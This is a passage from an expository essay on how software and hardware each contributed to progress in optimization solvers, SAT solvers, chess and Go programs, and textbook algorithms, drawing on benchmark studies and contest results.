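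One of these ideas was a general cutting plane that Ralph Gomory published around 1960. According to the survey *Operational Research* (2023), good results with it in the 1990s were a big surprise because researchers had thought such cuts were only of theoretical interest. When Bixby and a colleague later switched off one type of cut at a time, removing Gomory's slowed the solver the most. Users therefore got the gain when the solver was released, long after most of the research behind it was done. A developer can add a backlog of published ideas quickly, but can't repeat the gain once the backlog is used up.

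In the mid-1980s, many people thought linear programming software had progressed about as far as it could. Then interior-point methods arrived, and competition from them revived work on the simplex method. Bixby measured an average 3,300-fold software speedup between 1988 and 2004, about twice the hardware gain. The solve time for one production-planning model fell from 29.8 days to 59 seconds on the same machine, a 43,500-fold speedup.

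After 2004, Bixby saw "essentially no improvements" in the standard algorithms, and in 2017 he still described progress as slight. About 2% of real-world mixed-integer programs still could not be solved because their linear programs were too hard. The ninefold gain that Koch and colleagues measured is consistent with this because it covers the years from 2001 and includes better preprocessing and the use of several cores. They note that often the fastest available choice improved even though no single algorithm became faster.

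Theoretical advances don't necessarily end such a stall. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the running time of one method for solving linear programs grows only moderately with their size, but the method was too slow in practice for any widely used solver to adopt. The strongly polynomial algorithm of 2026 likewise answers a theoretical question, and any practical speedup would have to be measured separately.

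### Linear programming on graphics processors

The largest recent gains in linear programming come from running a different kind of method on graphics processors (GPUs). A GPU has thousands of small cores that work well when they all perform the same operation on different numbers. Simplex and interior-point methods repeatedly solve large systems of equations, which is hard to divide up this way. As late as 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used GPUs.

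The newer approach, a first-order method called PDLP, alternates between adjusting a production plan and adjusting a price for each limited resource. If the workshop's plan needs more carpentry than is available, the price of carpentry rises. Products that use a lot of carpentry then look less profitable, so the next plan contains fewer of them. The prices settle at $150 for an hour of carpentry and $50 for an hour of painting. At those prices, the available hours are worth $2,100 in total. The plan of 3 tables and 1.5 cabinets earns the same amount, which proves that it is optimal. Each adjustment takes only simple multiplications and additions, which a GPU can do in parallel, but reaching an accurate answer may take many rounds.

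In *cuPDLP-C*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) solved zib03 to moderate accuracy in 916 seconds on one GPU, compared with the earlier 16.5 hours. But on 49 standard test problems, their program was on average about twice as slow as COPT, even with its best presolve and a much looser accuracy requirement. At equal accuracy, it was about eight times slower and solved 41 problems to COPT's 48. It needed 0.1 seconds for one problem that took COPT 5.6 seconds, and nearly four minutes for another that COPT finished in 0.09 seconds.

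Larger machines have since extended the range of solvable problems. In September 2026, Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026), in *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, solved a route-planning problem with 1.185 billion variables in 9.9 minutes on eight GPUs. An earlier version of PDLP on ordinary processors had needed 21 hours. The gains varied widely across the same benchmark:

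| Problem | PDLP on ordinary processors | New solver on GPUs | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply Chain | 18.90 hours | 162 s | 420 |
| TSP-Gaia-100M | 21.06 hours | 593 s | 128 |
| World Shipping | 53.81 hours | 1,921 s | 101 |
| Mediterranean | 32.62 hours | 5,839 s | 20 |
| Heat Source Hard | not solved | not solved | undefined |

These figures combine hardware and software gains, and they depend on the old method chosen for comparison. Gurobi had solved Supply Chain in 2.5 hours on ordinary processors, and measured against that time, the gain on that problem falls from 420-fold to about 56-fold. Adding GPUs doesn't always help. On the Mediterranean problem, four GPUs took slightly longer than one for the same number of rounds, because exchanging data took more time than splitting the calculation saved.

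*H-PDLP* (Lu and Tang, 2026) reports that by late 2026, Gurobi, COPT, Xpress and other major solvers included GPU versions of PDLP. Solvers have also continued to compete on CPUs. In recent public benchmarks described by Huang and colleagues, COPT, first released in 2019, ranked first on both lists for linear programs, and COPT and two Huawei solvers took the top three places for mixed-integer programs. These rankings compare solvers on a fixed set of problems but don't measure how much any solver has improved.

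Mixed-integer solvers have so far gained less from GPUs, even though they solve linear programs at every step. Different nodes can require different calculations, which GPUs handle poorly. A branching solver is also fastest when each linear program ends at an exact corner, because the simplex method can quickly start the next one from there. First-order methods usually stop at an approximate answer instead. Many branches also lead to problems with no solution, which the solver must detect before it can discard them. Lu and Tang found that existing GPU solvers still have trouble doing this reliably. They designed H-PDLP to address the problem and, because the standard test collection was too small to evaluate it, assembled 334 linear programs that have no solution or no finite optimum.

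## Logic solvers: software and hardware gains that depend on each other

Logic solvers also search through combinations of yes-or-no decisions, but they only have to find out whether any combination satisfies a set of rules. Computer scientists call this problem Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. Engineers use SAT solvers to look for faults in chips and software, and some package managers use them to choose compatible program versions.

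Suppose a host can invite Ann, Ben and Cal and has three rules. A SAT solver needs each rule as a clause, a list of options of which at least one must be true:

1. Ann comes, or Ben comes.
2. Ann stays away, or Cal comes. (If Ann comes, Cal must come too.)
3. Ben stays away, or Cal stays away. (They can't both come.)

Two of the eight possible guest lists satisfy all three clauses: Ann with Cal, and Ben alone. The instance is therefore satisfiable. If no list worked, it would be unsatisfiable, and the solver would have to rule out every possibility. Each additional guest doubles the number of lists, yet today's solvers can handle some instances with millions of variables.

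### Backtracking and clause learning

In the early 1990s, the leading solvers used backtracking search. Such a solver guesses the value of one variable, works out what follows, and then guesses the value of another. When it reaches a contradiction, it takes back the latest guess and tries the opposite.

Suppose the host also considers Dee and Eli, who have rules of their own, and adds a fourth clause: Ann stays away, or Cal stays away, or Ben comes. The search might go like this:

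- The solver guesses that Dee comes and then that Eli comes. Neither guess affects the four clauses.
- It guesses that Ann comes.
- Clause 2 now forces Cal to come, and clause 3 forces Ben to stay away.
- Clause 4 forces Ben to come, which is a contradiction.

A backtracking solver now tries leaving Ann out. If that also fails later because of a rule about Eli, the solver changes its guess about Eli, guesses again that Ann comes, and reaches the same contradiction. It can reach that contradiction four times if it decides on two unrelated guests before Ann, and about a million times if it decides on 20.

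Clause learning prevents the repetition by working out why the contradiction occurred. If Ben comes, clause 3 requires Cal to stay away. If Ben stays away, clause 4 requires Ann or Cal to stay away. Either way, Ann or Cal stays away. But clause 2 doesn't allow Ann to come without Cal, so Ann can't come. The solver stores "Ann stays away" as a new clause, so that it never tries inviting her again, and jumps back past the guesses about Dee and Eli, which had nothing to do with the conflict.

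Learned clauses are usually longer than this one. They take up memory, and checking them takes time, so solvers regularly delete the less useful ones.

Clause learning can make solvers much faster. The solver researcher João Marques-Silva compared historical solvers on nine instances, and Grace reproduces the times. On one instance, the backtracking solver Posit from 1994 needed 311 seconds, while Grasp, an early clause-learning solver from 1996, needed 0.02. On another, the time fell from 13.57 seconds to 0.22, about a 60-fold speedup. No solver tested up to 2008 could solve a third instance, c6288, within the limit of 1,800 seconds. Collections like this one tend to overrepresent instances with fast progress.

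### Twenty years of solvers on two machines

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* pitted old solvers on a 2019 machine against new solvers on a 1999 one. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, who ran it, also published results for the other two combinations. The table shows how many of 200 instances each solver finished within 900 seconds, using at most 512 megabytes of memory:

| Solver | Year | Solved on 1999 machine | Solved on 2019 machine |
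|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |
| Best of the three old solvers | | 87 | 124 |
| Best of the three new solvers | | 124 | 198 |

New solvers on the old machine did slightly better on average than old solvers on the new machine. If an instance counts as solved when any of a group's three solvers solved it, both groups solved 124 instances.

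The last two rows show why we can't simply divide the credit between software and hardware. Replacing both raised the number of solved instances from 87 to 198, a gain of 111. The new machine alone added 37, as did the new solvers alone, and the remaining 37 required both. Counting the hardware upgrade first therefore credits hardware with 37 instances and software with 74, while counting the software upgrade first does the reverse.

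Comparing individual solvers can give even more lopsided results. In the most extreme pair in the table, twenty years of better hardware let Grasp solve only 3 more instances but let MapleSat19 solve 118 more. Hardware progress looks almost worthless when measured with Grasp, but seems to account for nearly all of the total gain when measured with MapleSat19, which solved only 4 more instances than Grasp on the old machine.

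Grasp's gain may be small because a weak search benefits little from a faster machine. If each additional variable doubles the work, a machine 16 times faster can handle only four more variables in the same time. MapleSat19 had won a major solver contest in 2019, and Fichte and colleagues were surprised that it did so badly on the old machine. They suspect that its data structures, its rules for learning and restarting, and its tuning for modern processors all contributed. On the old machine, it solved 77 instances, while MiniSat, a solver from 2008, solved 84. On the new one, MapleSat19 solved 195 and MiniSat solved 178.

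Tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the same dependence appears in solvers that Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style without hardware tricks:

| Knuth's solvers | Solved on 1999 machine | Solved on 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 6 | 4 |
| Backtracking with preprocessing | 4 | 45 |
| Clause learning | 31 | 98 |
| Clause learning with preprocessing | 31 | 104 |

Preprocessing, the counterpart of presolve in optimization solvers, did not help on the old machine, but on the new one it let backtracking solve 41 more instances. Without preprocessing, backtracking gained nothing from the new machine, while clause learning solved three times as many instances.

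The counts can't go above 200, and the new solvers came close to that on the new machine, so the results may understate the combined gain.

Chan and colleagues raised the concern that some software progress in AI may have been possible only because of extra hardware, and these results are a measured example of that from logic solvers. Two decades of better solvers would have let a laboratory solve 37 more instances on a 1999 machine and 74 more on a 2019 machine. The gain on the 1999 machine might have been somewhat larger if developers had kept designing solvers for old machines. Dependence on hardware is still a practical problem. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the contest moved that year from machines with 128 gigabytes of memory to machines with 30, and several runs crashed.

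### Yearly gains in contests

Grace also used the contests of 2007, 2009 and 2011 to measure how much faster solvers became on instances they could already handle, which solved counts don't show. Grace compared the fastest times on 189 industrial and handcrafted instances that at least one entrant solved in each of two consecutive contests. On average, the fastest solver needed 35% less time after two years, or 19% less per year. The results varied widely, with about 6% of the times changing by less than 1% and a few instances taking two to ten times as long.

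The average reduction in time per year also depended on the period and on how hard the instance had been:

| Fastest time in the earlier contest | 2007–2009 | 2009–2011 | Both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 8% | 21% | 9% |
| 1 to 100 seconds | 12% | 21% | 14% |
| Over 100 seconds | 16% | 43% | 24% |
| All instances | 13% | 36% | 19% |

Speed doubles in about five years if solving time falls 13% per year, and in about a year and a half if it falls 36%. The organizers changed machines for the 2011 contest, and the new ones had a slower clock but 16 times as much memory and a larger cache (fast memory close to the processor). Grace thought the new machines probably couldn't explain the whole difference between the periods. This is hard to judge, because the time leap results show that a new machine can help new solvers much more than old ones.

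Gains were larger on hard instances than on easy ones, as they were for optimization solvers. Some of this difference again comes from sorting the instances by their earlier solving times, which are noisy.

Grace also studied randomly generated instances, which the organizers drew anew each year from the same 25 types. Roughly half of these instances are satisfiable, and satisfiable and unsatisfiable instances take very different amounts of time to solve, so Grace looked at the 25th and 75th percentile times for each type. At the 25th percentile, types that had taken under a second became about 25% slower per year, while those that had taken more than 100 seconds needed only 12% of their earlier time two years later. At the 75th percentile, the harder types did not improve more than the easier ones.

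Grace summarizes progress in these contests as 5 to 15% a year. Several of the study's results are higher, including 19% for the industrial and handcrafted instances and 29% for one of the two points in the random rankings (the other is 12%). The 5 to 15% range fits the first period and the easier instances better than the whole record. Grace's averages also leave out instances that went from unsolved to solved, so the range is best read as a low estimate.

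### Thirty years of contest winners

Marques-Silva in 2019 and Karem Sakallah in 2023, who created the solver Grasp, were prominent among those arguing that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in close to two decades. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) set out to refute this in *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution* by running contest winners from 1992 to 2022 on the same machines, with up to 5,000 seconds per instance. Of the 400 instances from the 2022 contest, Grasp solved 7, Chaff (2001) solved 47, MiniSat (2008) solved 190, and Kissat (2021 version) solved 284.

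The evidence partly supports both sides. The number of solved instances quadrupled in the seven years from Chaff to MiniSat, then rose by half over the next thirteen. The later gains came from many additions, such as simplifying clauses during the search and switching between modes suited to satisfiable and unsatisfiable instances. Both sides also have some stake in the answer, since Biere and Fleury helped develop Kissat.

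The size of the gain depends heavily on when the instances were collected. The table compares MiniSat with the Kissat version that won in 2022:

| Contest the instances come from | Instances | Solved by MiniSat (2008) | Solved by Kissat (2022) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 67 | 80 | 19% |
| 2011 | 300 | 193 | 249 | 29% |
| 2019 | 400 | 178 | 256 | 44% |
| 2020 | 400 | 112 | 277 | 147% |
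| 2021 | 400 | 184 | 290 | 58% |
| 2022 | 400 | 190 | 281 | 48% |

Every row uses the same two programs and the same machine. Entrants submit many of the new instances, so recent collections probably contain more of the problems current developers are working on.

More hardware can add surprisingly little to a good modern solver. *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a blog post by SAtRes, a research group in Karlsruhe, reports that the winner of the 2026 main track solved 276 instances with one core and 5,000 seconds per instance. The group's own solver solved 300 with 32 cores and 1,000 seconds, and 301 with 800 cores and 200 seconds. The 32-core setup allowed 6.4 times as much processor time as the single-core one and solved 24 more instances. The 800-core setup allowed five times as much processor time as the 32-core one and solved one more instance, though it also cut the maximum wait to a fifth.

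### Solvers that AI agents rewrite

In early experiments, language models rewrote individual decision rules inside a solver. Sun and coauthors found that one solver modified this way beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 collections of instances, but beat the much stronger Kissat on only 4. In 2025, a version of Kissat that its developers had optimized with language models won the main track of the yearly contest. Codel and colleagues report that it solved 327 of 400 instances, compared with 321 for the runner-up. It led by 173 to 163 on satisfiable instances but was not among the top three on unsatisfiable ones.

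In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) let AI agents change an entire solver. Their system, SATLUTION, started from the code of five solvers from the 2024 contest. One Claude model planned changes and another wrote the code. Each new version had to pass correctness checks before it ran on the 400 contest instances from 2024, and the results guided the next round. There were about 70 rounds.

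Several of the changes let the solver adjust itself during a run. For example, it could choose among different clauses to learn from the same conflict. It could also vary how much effort it spent shortening stored clauses, which helped on unsatisfiable instances but could slow down satisfiable ones. The agents also made the solver use memory more compactly and added a method for skipping combinations that are equivalent by symmetry. Yu and colleagues could not tell how much each change contributed because the changes were too entangled.

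The gains held on the 2025 instances, which the agents had never used. The three best versions solved 347, 345 and 344, compared with 334 and 331 for that year's top two solvers on the same machines. The best version therefore solved about 4% more instances than the winner, at a total cost below $20,000. People still had to help with correctness failures and memory errors, and in the later rounds they also set the general direction.

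The agents improved the solver in different ways depending on how Yu and colleagues scored them. When the main score was the number of solved instances, the agents mostly made the solver better at unsatisfiable ones. After the researchers added a score that also rewarded speed, the agents turned to satisfiable instances.

Much larger gains are possible when a solver only has to work on one kind of problem. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had agents write solvers from scratch for 189 families of instances, with the instances in each family coming from the same source. An agent could use 80% of a family's instances to develop its solver, and the researchers tested the solver on the rest. They compared it with whichever overall contest winner from 2023 to 2026 did best on the family's development instances. They scored each solver by its average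 running time, counting each unsolved instance as twice the 600-second limit.

The specialists scored better on 64% of the families. The geometric mean improvement was 12-fold, or 5-fold including the time needed to check the answers. Excluding checking time, the improvement was more than a thousandfold on 32 families. On one family, the specialist was 917 times better before checking time was included but almost four times worse than the general solver afterward, because it quickly produced proofs that took very long to check.

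Green and colleagues found that the agents recognized the structure of the original problem and applied known methods to it, rather than inventing new algorithms. In one family of problems, the task is to decide whether a given number of rooks can stand on a chessboard without attacking each other. A general solver works through thousands of clauses, while the specialized solver detects the chessboard problem in them and counts more rooks than rows.

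Within a family, the gains mostly carried over to unseen instances, with a median test score only 1% worse than on the development instances. But on one family the specialist did 10,000 times worse than the general solver, because the test set included an instance with renamed variables and reordered clauses, unlike any the agent had seen. Without that instance, the specialist did 14 times better than the general solver. Most specialists reject instances from other families.

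A general solver that combines more than a hundred earlier specialized solvers won the category for satisfiable instances at the 2026 contest. Results in practical use were weaker. Green and colleagues put specialized solvers into five real systems, including circuit checkers and a package manager, and the solvers beat the existing tools on new inputs in two of them. Some of the existing tools save time by not producing proofs or by reusing work from one query to the next, and the specialized solvers could do neither.

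## Chess and Go programs: steady gains, then a change of method

A solver runs until it finds an answer, but a chess program can almost never search all the possible continuations of a game. It plays the best move it can find in the time it has, so faster chips and better methods mostly make it play better rather than finish sooner. To measure algorithmic progress in games, researchers therefore have to convert wins, draws and losses into equivalent amounts of compute.

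### Elo ratings

The usual scale for playing strength is the Elo rating, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If one player leads by d points, its expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives 91%. Magnus Carlsen set the human record in chess in 2014 with a rating of 2,882.

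A list's predictions depend only on the differences between its ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would not change the predictions. Ratings from different lists are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same program.

### How a chess program picks a move

A traditional chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then scores each position it reaches. A handwritten scoring rule might count a knight as three pawns and add a little for a well-protected king. The program assumes each side will play its best move, and works back from the scores to find the move with the best guaranteed score.

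Suppose each side always has 10 possible moves. A program that looks four moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, must score 10,000 positions, and one that looks six ahead must score a million. A shortcut called alpha–beta search skips many of them. If White's first option guarantees an even game, and Black can answer the second option by winning a knight, the program can drop the second option without checking Black's other replies. If the program happens to try the best moves first, it scores only about 200 of the 10,000 positions, or 2,000 of the million. The speedup is 50-fold for the shorter search and 500-fold for the longer one, so the gain is scale-dependent.

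Even with such shortcuts, each further level of search multiplies the work. Grace cites an estimate that a program needs six times the speed to search one level deeper. In the 1970s, the developer of the chess machine Belle played versions with different search depths against each other. Each extra level added about 200 points up to a rating of 2,000, and less above that. Together, these figures imply that doubling the speed of a program rated below 2,000 adds about 77 points.

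Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, measured the decline over a wider range, using a 2016 version of the leading open-source program, Stockfish. Hippke played it against a copy with half the thinking time, then halved the time again and again. Single steps are noisy: one doubling added 108 points and the next only 35. Some also rest on just 100 games, too few to measure a small gap reliably. Grouping the doublings in fours shows the pattern more clearly:

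| Positions searched per move | Rating before | Rating after | Gain from 16 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,300 | 1,903 | 2,802 | 899 |
| 68,300 to 1.1 million | 2,802 | 3,205 | 403 |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 3,205 | 3,302 | 97 |

A likely reason is that a strong program already finds a good move in most positions, so extra search rarely changes its choice. How the gain shrinks also depends on the program. For Houdini 3, a doubling still added 70 points at about 4 million positions per move, whereas Stockfish's gain fell below that at about 1 million.

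Chips have become faster by a roughly constant factor each year. If every doubling of compute added the same number of Elo points, this growth would make Elo rise in a straight line. But each doubling adds fewer points to any one program than the last, so a straight line over many decades also requires something else, such as better programs or faster growth in compute.

### Fifty points and one stone a year

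Chess programs have improved at a nearly constant rate. Grace found that they gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and attributed about half of this to hardware. That share depends on how many points a program gains when hardware speed doubles. If speed doubles every two years, a gain of 50 points per doubling explains half of the yearly improvement, and a gain of 100 points explains all of it.

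Two historians of computer chess attributed the whole rise in playing strength from 1978 to 1989 to deeper search on faster machines. Grace found this implausible because it would mean that software made almost no progress in eleven years. Later evidence shows that software could matter a great deal. On equivalent hardware, Rybka 4.1 rated about 200 points higher than its predecessor Rybka 1.1, the best program of early 2006.

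In Go, players place stones on a board to surround territory, and a weaker player can receive a handicap of several free stones. One stone is roughly the difference between neighboring amateur ranks. Go programs improved by about one stone a year over three decades, though less steadily than chess programs. In a yearly challenge against strong young players, the handicap programs needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year, but they made no progress during one three-year stretch.

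Go has too many possible moves for the deep searches used in chess, and a good scoring rule was hard to write. From 2006, leading programs instead used Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays out many games from the current position, largely at random, counts how often each first move leads to a win, and spends more simulated games on the promising moves. Doubling the number of simulated games added around 100 points in the middle of the range and less at the top. In a 2008 test, the leading program MoGo played about as well with 64 simulated games per move as FatMan did with 1,024. Grace estimates that compute explained about half of Go's overall progress, though many tournament records don't control for hardware.

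### The jump of 2008

The Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list shows how easily gains from software and hardware can be confused. Between 2007 and 2012, all of the rise in its top rating came in one large jump at the end of 2008. The association moved some programs to a new computer then, with twice the clock speed, four cores instead of one and eight times as much memory. But a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time.

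Grace separated the effects of software and hardware by looking at other lists. Two lists that had not changed hardware also showed large jumps around then, so Rybka 3 was much stronger. The new machine gave the average program on the Swedish list 120 points, roughly the amount by which the Swedish jump exceeded the others, so hardware had contributed too.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* puts the jump at four years of ordinary progress and finds no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. Rating methods can also produce false jumps. In early 2012, another rating list lowered the ratings of all its top programs by around 200 points at once, although the same programs were still available.

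### Software for small and large computers

If doubling computing power helps less at the top, the measured gain from software depends on the level of play. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021) therefore divides progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wanted to know how much additional research effort improves software. He chose chess because it has a long history and consistent measurements, but noted that other fields are closer to future AI.

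Christiano proposed two matches. The first measures how little compute the new program needs to beat the old one running on its original hardware. The second measures how much compute the old program needs to keep up with the new one running on modern hardware. Suppose the new program needs only 1% of the old program's compute to win the first match, and the old program needs 10,000 times the new program's compute in the second. Better software then accounts for a factor of 100, and adaptation to bigger computers accounts for the remaining factor of 100. The estimate for better software may be too low, because developers stopped designing programs for slow machines.

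In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) had already tried something close to the first match by slowing down the 2016 version of Stockfish. Hippke estimated that it would have played at world champion Garry Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop computer. IBM had needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat Kasparov in 1997. When Hippke later used measured Stockfish speeds on old processors instead of general processor ratings, the estimate moved from 1994 to 1997. Chess programs running on the ordinary PCs of their day reached that level only around 2006, so better software was worth about ten years of hardware progress.

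Christiano used these results to compare Stockfish with Fritz, the winner of the 1995 world computer championship. With modern software, a team could have won that championship using about one-fiftieth of the compute, while modern hardware would have cut the winner's spending on compute by a factor of well over 1,000. Software therefore halved the required compute about every three and a half years over two decades. The 50-fold estimate comes from rating curves and a rough match of thinking times, not from games against the 1995 Fritz, which Hippke could not connect to today's testing software.

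Software looks far more important than hardware, however, when the goal is modern strength, because old programs gain so little from extra compute at that level that they could hardly reach it on any machine. Both answers are correct, just as both rows of the logic-solver comparison were. The factor of 50 is the relevant one for a team sent back to 1995 with two decades of chess research.

### Old programs on new machines

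The second match was hard to run with a 1990s program. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) played a recent Stockfish against Rebel 6, from a series that had won a world championship in 1992. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which shows that the gap is large but not how large, since a gap of either 1,000 or 1,500 rating points could produce that result.

Hippke then compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021. The old version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the new one. Over the same eight years, good processors at a similar price became about eight times faster at running Stockfish, which raised the old version's rating by 189 points.

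The two versions were 379 points apart on a public rating list and 631 apart in Stockfish's own tests. One of Christiano's readers had objected to such ratings because games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate improvements. Hippke divided the 189 points gained from faster chips by each gap and concluded that compute explained 30 to 50% of progress. But both gaps come from games on equal hardware, so they contain only software progress. Total progress also includes the 189 points, which makes the hardware share 33% with the smaller gap and 23% with the larger. Counted in doublings of compute, hardware contributed three and software five, or 38% and 62%. These games were also very short, at 30 seconds or less.

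Memory is another possible source of error. Hippke's first experiment gave Stockfish 1 gigabyte throughout, which Hippke acknowledged was "almost unheard of" on a 1994 machine. The error is probably small, because Hippke later found that the amount of memory changes Stockfish's rating by only a few points. The experiments may also have understated Stockfish's strength on old hardware, because they ran it almost unchanged, and tuning it for an old processor might have made it a few times faster.

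Christiano also asked to have stored knowledge removed if producing it in the 1990s would have taken too much compute. One example is the endgame table, a complete list of correct results for positions with few pieces. Tables for seven pieces take up 140 terabytes and add about 50 points. Leaving them in would count gains that came from large computers as improvements in programming.

### Compute in five fields

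Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, credit hardware with more. They compared performance with the compute used in two games and three practical fields:

| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation explained by compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts | 18 to 22 | error about 0.3 °F smaller | 73–94% |
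| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | drilling success up 43 percentage points | 85% |

From 1957 to 2019, chess programs gained 37.6 points a year and used 38% more compute each year. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 242 points, the extra compute would account for about 34 of the 37.6. Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power explains 49 to 94% of the improvement in the five fields.

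Thompson and colleagues' percentages measure how closely results follow compute, not how much of the improvement compute caused. If a team doubled its computing power every two years and improved its algorithm on the same schedule, results would follow compute almost perfectly even if the algorithm caused most of the improvement. Thompson and colleagues argue that engineers in these fields have shown by experiment that more compute improves results, and that organizations would not otherwise spend hundreds of millions of dollars on it. This is good evidence that compute helps, but it doesn't separate the effect of compute from that of the software written to use it. For weather forecasting, they themselves credit both computing power and "the algorithms needed to harness it".

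The protein-folding result is especially weak on this point because two of its five data points are AlphaFold 1 and 2, neural-network systems that changed the method as well as the amount of compute. The oil result comes from a single company and is adjusted for wells becoming harder to find each year.

The chess figures also fit Christiano's third category. Across six decades of programs, each doubling of compute went with about 73 more points. For the single version of Stockfish that Hippke tested, the gain from a doubling fell from an average of 225 points at the lowest compute levels to 24 at the highest. Developers designed each generation of programs for the computers of its day, which is probably why the long-run trend is much straighter than the curve for any one program. The trend therefore doesn't show what would happen if compute grew while programs stayed the same, or if programs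 improved while compute stayed the same.

### Learned evaluation and self-play

Neural networks learn to score positions from examples, so programmers no longer have to decide what a knight or a safe king is worth. In 2015, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo combined such networks with Monte Carlo tree search and beat the European Go champion 5–0. The next year it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1.

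Its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned through self-play. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses both to choose better moves than the network would alone. After each game, training adjusts the network to better predict the search's moves and the game's result. The improved network then guides later searches. In 2017, AlphaZero reached the level of Stockfish 8 after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games and drew the rest, though it ran on Google's specialized chips and Stockfish ran on ordinary processors.

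Self-play moves much of the compute from playing to training. Suppose a program with handwritten rules needs 100 units of compute per game, while a program trained by self-play needs 1 unit per game but a million units to train. A rating list counts only the compute used during play, and by that measure the new program is 100 times more efficient. When training is included, the new program uses less compute in total only after about 10,100 games.

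A change of method can also leave no old result to compare with the new one. One of Christiano's readers pointed out that KataGo, a neural Go program, reaches a strong amateur rank on one processor core while considering only one simulated continuation per move. Old programs can't reach that rank even on large clusters. The same reader attributed most of the improvement to hardware that made training practical, since the search methods were fairly old. Another view is that working out how to train such networks was a large software advance. The contributions of hardware and software are hard to separate, because the training method would have been of little use on the computers of the 1990s.

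Neural programs also lose more strength on slow machines than programs with handwritten rules do. Hippke estimated that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero, would reach a rating of about 3,000 on a 1990s Pentium processor. The version of Stockfish with handwritten rules reached the same rating with about half the compute. On modern hardware, especially graphics processors, neural programs could match or beat that version, so the change of method was another gain that depended on the scale of compute.

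Handwritten evaluation kept improving for a while. Stockfish's developers reported that version 11 was 150 points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero two years earlier. In August 2020 they added a small neural network designed to run on ordinary processors. A single chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can reuse most of its previous calculation. The developers kept alpha–beta search and used the network to score the positions it reached. Against version 11, the first release with the network won about ten times as many pairs of games as it lost. The developers removed the handwritten evaluation altogether in version 16.1.

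This complicates Hippke's comparison of versions 3 and 13, because only version 13 had a neural network. The factor of 32 includes the network's benefit during play but not the compute used to train it.

Development used a lot of compute even without neural training. Since 2013, Stockfish's developers have tested proposed changes by playing tens of thousands of games on volunteers' computers, and the program gained 120 points in the first year of this testing. By November 2026, the tests had used more than 20,900 years of processor time and over 10 billion games. The added strength is software progress if we count only the compute used during play, but finding it took a large and growing number of experiments.

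### Stockfish and its rivals in 2026

Stockfish is still the strongest chess program that runs on ordinary processors, with a rating of about 3,650 on one widely used list. Its developers report that version 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44 points over version 18. They had reported a gain of up to 46 points for version 18 over version 17. These numbers come from games against the previous version, so they probably exaggerate the gains against other opponents.

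Measured in time, recent gains are larger than the long-run rate Christiano found for the 1995 level of play. Stockfish's developers say that version 17, released about three years after version 14, analyzes games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality. This comparison is at modern strength, where the newest methods do best.

Stockfish's training now depends partly on another program, Leela. Stockfish's developers trained the network in version 19 on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong Leela network. The Leela network is slower to run, but its scores train a network fast enough to use during search.

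For several years, Leela was Stockfish's usual opponent in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a long-running contest on powerful computers. A newer program called Reckless took Leela's place in the season that ended in April 2026. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish won 59–41 over 100 games, which corresponds to a lead of about 63 Elo points. Leela returned to the final of the championship's cup in November, and Stockfish won that too.

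Ideas spread quickly between these programs. PlentyChess, another strong newcomer, introduced network inputs that describe which pieces threaten each other. According to its release notes in the forum thread *New engine releases & news H1 2026*, Stockfish, Reckless and other leading programs have since adopted them. PlentyChess also needed many speed improvements to make the larger network worthwhile, because a more accurate score can weaken a program if calculating it leaves too little time to search.

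## Textbook algorithms: half barely improve, a few are transformed

Researchers measure a solver or a chess program by running it, so the result depends on the machine, the test problems and the time limit. For textbook algorithms, they can instead work out on paper how many steps each one needs, which lets them compare many unrelated problems on the same terms.

### Counting steps on paper

A simple way to sort n names is to compare each name with every other, which takes about n²/2 comparisons. Merge sort splits the list into halves, sorts each half the same way and merges the results. It takes about n log n comparisons, where log n is the number of times n can be halved before reaching 1.

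An algorithm's asymptotic complexity describes how the number of steps it takes grows with the size of its input, n. Computer scientists write it in forms such as O(n²) or O(n log n), leaving out constant factors and smaller terms, so 0.5(n² + n) becomes O(n²). They usually count the worst case, the input of a given size that takes the most steps.

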